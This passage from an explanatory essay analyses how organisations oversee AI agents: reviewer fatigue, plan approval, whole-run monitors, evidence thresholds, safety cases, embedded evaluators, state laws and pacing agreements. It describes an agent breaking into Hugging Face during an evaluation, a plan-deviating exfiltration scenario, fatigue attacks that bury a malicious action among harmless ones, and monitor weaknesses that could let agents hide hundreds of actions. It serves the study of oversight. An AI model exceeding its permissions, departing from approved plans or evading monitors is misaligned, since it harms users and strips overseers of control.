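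Attackers can also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that referred 88% of routine actions sent the reviewer 44 requests from 50 harmless actions, which tired the reviewer enough to approve the malicious action about 40% of the time. With a guard that referred 26% of routine actions, the reviewer stayed fresh until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either guard, so referring fewer actions makes the attacker do more work but doesn't prevent the attack.

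Mitchell and colleagues propose other ways to protect reviewers' attention. They want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments and to build screens that help people work out what an agent is doing. They want organisations that use agents to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep up their professional skills. These ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and airports already limit how long a screener can inspect images. Rotation has a drawback, however, because a new reviewer doesn't know what the agent did in the past hour. Friction can also fail. Mitchell and colleagues note that people don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful reasoning in the middle of a task, so they may dismiss an extra warning as automatically as they dismissed the previous 50 prompts.

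### Plans, monitors and exceptions

Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one, which saves labour and attention. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject single actions. However, the agent may do something the plan didn't mention, and programmers who treat the plan as an accurate guide can easily miss it.

Monitoring an agent's whole task could reduce the risk that it departs from a plan a person approved. OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews the entire run, instead of a single action, for signs that the agent is getting round a user's restriction. Suppose a person approves a plan to "share the test results", and the agent then copies a customer file, compresses it and uploads it to a public site. A check of the copying step alone would find nothing wrong, but a monitor that had the plan and the full sequence could spot the mismatch.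 The case for combining plan approval with monitoring still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, since the rate at which people reject plans doesn't show how many dangerous plans they stop.

Automated checks can also handle routine actions and leave people to judge the exceptions. Anthropic's comparison of its classifier with paid testers is the best direct evidence for this, although Anthropic tested the classifier and the people separately. This approach works only if agents can't evade the monitor. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for about three weeks to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the researchers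 it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

A company that relies on such a monitor therefore needs people whose job is to attack it. In a statement of research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system.

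All these measures remove some human checks. Keeping every check and adding the new ones could be less safe, because people bypass controls that slow them down too much, as the many Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks suggest. Suppose a strict control stops 90% of harmful actions when it is on, but half of users switch it off. It would stop 45% overall. A lighter control that stops 60% and that 95% of users leave on would stop 57%.

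Anyone who wants to drop a control can point to colleagues who already ignore it. Before dropping one, a company should measure how many people use each control and how much each one stops. It could also make strict controls less annoying. For a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a live database, it can set a technical barrier that individual users cannot remove.

### Rules made in advance

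Organisations relax oversight partly because of fatigue, but deadlines and rivals also give them a motive to read ambiguous evidence generously. Setting an evidence threshold in advance limits this, because people choose the standard before they know whether their product meets it.

The threshold has to specify the number of attempts allowed as well as the result required. Suppose a company will stop reviewing an agent after 3,000 clean actions in a row. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions has a 5% chance of passing on the first try. But if the company restarts the count after every failure, perhaps with a small fix that doesn't help, the agent has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. An accurate report of a clean run would then be poor evidence that the agent is reliable.

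A company is free to change the threshold itself. Anthropic dropped one of its thresholds for automated research two weeks after saying it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it. The company had reasons, and a threshold written years earlier may well measure the wrong thing. A sensible compromise would be to let a company revise a threshold at any time but apply a looser version only from the next model onwards. Companies would then gain less from loosening a threshold just as it began to constrain them.

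Expiry dates on exceptions are meant to limit oversight drift. For the managers in the earlier example, who grant ten exceptions a month, a three-month limit would leave about 30 in force after a year instead of 120, if nobody renewed any. The permissions that programmers save in Claude Code could expire in the same way. The main weakness is that people can start approving renewals without reading them, as with other prompts. Requiring someone other than the requester to renew each exception would help, but it would also take some of that person's attention. Support for expiry dates comes from this kind of reasoning and from accident histories such as NASA's, where waivers accumulated, rather than from any trial.

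Someone outside the product team should also be able to stop work. A product manager sees the full cost of a delay but may never learn which accident it prevented. Suppose a pause costs $50,000, and one serious alert in 200 is a real emergency that would cause $20 million of damage. Each pause would prevent $100,000 of damage on average, twice its cost, but the manager would remember 199 of every 200 pauses as a waste. A safety officer whom the company blames only for accidents has the opposite bias and may stop work too often. The power to stop work is effective only if the officer can get information independently. NASA's senior reviewers could have stopped a launch, but they depended on the project's engineers for evidence about the O-rings.

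### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Requiring one before work continues puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. This addresses both competitive pressure and the pressure to use each model to build the next, since a company needs more than a lack of proven danger to continue.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a safety case required only before public release would have come too late. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for developers to agree on how to evaluate their most advanced models and attack the models' safety cases by the time anyone first uses them, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A stricter rule would require a new safety case at set points during training, because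 a model can gain dangerous abilities long before it is finished.

A safety case for Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests would have rested on the claim that the test machines had no internet access. Asking for evidence would have revealed that this was false. But a safety case that only repeated what both companies believed would still have looked complete. The value of a safety case therefore depends on whether someone with no stake in the answer looks for flaws in it.

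There is little evidence on how much safety cases would reduce the risks of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project imagines a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In its example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, but both figures are the judgement of one group of forecasters. Gan uses them as inputs to the race model described earlier, so that model's results can't confirm them.

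### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who see only what a company publishes have trouble judging its safety case or any other claim about its internal oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to the proposal without waiting for rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

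CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish its findings. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It therefore wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

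OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

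| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| What they can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Selected models, training data, and records of flagged behaviour and interventions |
| Known limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI must approve employees in advance or be told before substantive conversations |
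| What they can publish | Findings without a veto, subject to narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Reports, with an explanation of the conditions and limits of the work |

Critics don't think OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said colleagues "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short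 of employee-like access.

The missing messages matter particularly for oversight drift. An assessor can learn from documents that two people must approve a training run. Colleagues mention to each other whether the second person reads anything before approving, but this seldom appears in a policy.

The short visit to OpenAI in the summer is the best evidence that embedded evaluators find things a company has missed. It doesn't show that they change what the company does when acting on a finding would be expensive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Companies also choose their own evaluators, so a group that publishes harsh findings could lose its access, and one that wants to keep working may soften its conclusions without being asked. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in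 the company they examine, which would remove one conflict of interest but not the pressure to stay on good terms with the company. Having a regulator choose the evaluators would address that pressure more directly.

### What the law adds

A company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants. Several American states have passed laws on advanced AI, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315).

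California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. It also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These reports could reveal that people are approving work without reading it, which an audit of documents would not find. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on a product team who notices the problem may have to rely on other laws.

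Amodei now considers transparency laws insufficient, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders. According to The Decoder's summary, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He modelled the proposal on the FAA's inspection of aircraft. But the FAA delegated so much of its work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees that it lost much of its ability to check them. An AI regulator with few experts of its own would also be tempted to delegate its work to the companies it oversees.

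Courts can also act. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI may refute these allegations, but if the case proceeds, it could make internal messages public, like those that revealed Boeing's decisions.

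Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its duties have not yet taken effect. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but do not address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. Awareness of the bias is also only a modest defence. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a course on evaluating a language model's output, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. An ordinary coding agent would generally fall outside the high-risk category, so the article does little for a programmer who has saved many permissions for such an agent.

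### The White House Accord

None of these measures changes how much a company gains by moving first. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach, which the president called "self-policing", with his June order for a voluntary system in which the government would examine advanced models before release.

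The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive reports and make sure that the company fixes problems. These controls could give someone outside the product team the power to intervene. However, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose an evaluator and a scope that suit it, although the signatories promised to meet regularly and develop standards.

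The Accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much as before from going faster, and the race doesn't slow. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs put more effort into safety, but Gan finds that this effect is limited. If every racing lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, five times the baseline share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. These percentages depend on the model's invented scenario, so the difference between 54% and 4% is more informative than either figure.

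### Agreements to slow down

Amodei's September essay also called for pacing, which would give companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. In 2023 he thought pacing made little sense because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weaker models of the time. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also outlined legislation that includes speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

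OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Developers would agree on a limit that no model may pass until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If the model gives the tokens that actually appear probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

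perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki recommends perplexity as a common metric for progress across the industry, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

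An evaluator can quickly measure a model's perplexity on a text the developer has never seen. But developers divide text into tokens differently, which affects the result. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of about 5.7, although they predict the passage equally well. A fair limit would need a common unit, such as perplexity per character. Reinforcement learning and better tools can also make an agent much more capable without improving its predictions, which is presumably one reason Pachocki wants other measurements too.

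The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might begin. Until someone does, we can't tell whether it would slow anyone down. Mowshowitz considers it an excellent sign that OpenAI has since released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which others would need to negotiate a number for the limit.

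Anthropic also hopes that competition can improve safety. Amodei says he asks people who join because of one of the company's safety practices to tell the employers they turned down why they did so, and that those employers then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but doubts the larger strategy. He argues that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that what it considers good practice is still far from adequate.

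### Objections to pacing

Nobody can rely on an agreement to slow down unless they can see whether others are keeping it. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to checking this. His view is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Evaluators with narrow assignments wouldn't be enough, because they could confirm that one training run had stopped without knowing about another. Elon Musk, who supported Amodei's call, thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect customers but move the risk into internal deployment, where outsiders have the least visibility.

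Foreign rivals are a harder problem because they can catch up while the companies in an agreement slow down. Suppose those companies are L months ahead of everyone else and slow to a fraction g of full speed, while the others continue as before. The others catch up after L/(1 − g) months. In that time the leaders make progress that would have taken them gL/(1 − g) months at full speed. The difference is L months, so they gain L months for safety work, whatever speed they choose. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders are ahead by roughly that much, slowing down alone would gain 3 to 12 months, compared with the one to two years that Amodei wants.

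The leaders could slow down for longer if the followers slowed down too, perhaps because they learn partly by copying the leaders, or if the leaders widened the gap first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports the second approach and wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and prevent the theft and copying of American models. This approach makes it harder to negotiate a slowdown with the followers. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes China's Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Since then, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit development.

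Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A law that applied to every developer would avoid the problem. Companies might also avoid it by each announcing their own limits and adjusting them after watching the others, since the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model needs no contract. But a regulator could see such announcements as a hidden agreement.

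Many people suspect that the companies are acting in their own interest. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible share offering when Amodei published his first essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic and xAI were calling for caution while continuing to invest heavily. Alberto mentions the interpretation that the essay was marketing. A speed limit could also protect the companies already ahead, and expensive audits burden small developers more than large ones.

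Pacing could still be a good idea, because a rule can benefit its author and also make everyone safer. But the author's interest is a reason to check what they would give up under their own proposal. Anthropic made a real concession by letting METR publish findings that Anthropic can't veto, and it did so before any rival. Supporting a speed limit that has no number requires no concession yet. An agreement would be easier to trust if the leading companies had no control over where the limit was set, and if smaller developers whose models fell well below it were exempt from the audits.

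| Measure | Pressure it acts on | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking reviewers about fewer, riskier actions | Approval fatigue | Moderate: a simulation, and a falling catch rate in one developer's study |
| Rotation, breaks and deliberate friction | Approval fatigue, automation bias | Indirect: research and practice in other fields |
| Reviewing plans instead of steps | Approval fatigue, cost of review | Weak: mostly argument |
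| Automated checks, with people judging exceptions | Approval fatigue, cost of review | Moderate for replacing inattentive reviewers, weak for the combination |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Competition, deadlines | Sound statistical argument, but developers have changed their own thresholds |
| Expiry dates on exceptions | Oversight drift | Argument and accident histories |
| Authority to stop work outside the product team | Competition, deadlines | Accident histories, without a comparison group |
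| Safety cases before work continues | Competition, AI-driven research | Weak: argument and forecasters' judgement |
| Embedded evaluators | Competition, AI-driven research | Early but real: a pilot found unknown weaknesses |
| State transparency and whistleblower laws | Competition, AI-driven research | Too new to judge |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Automation bias | Weak: training in critical evaluation did not prevent errors |
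| White House Accord | Competition, in part | Weak: voluntary, with no limit on speed |
| Common limits on capability | Competition, AI-driven research | Formal models only, and no agreed limit to test |
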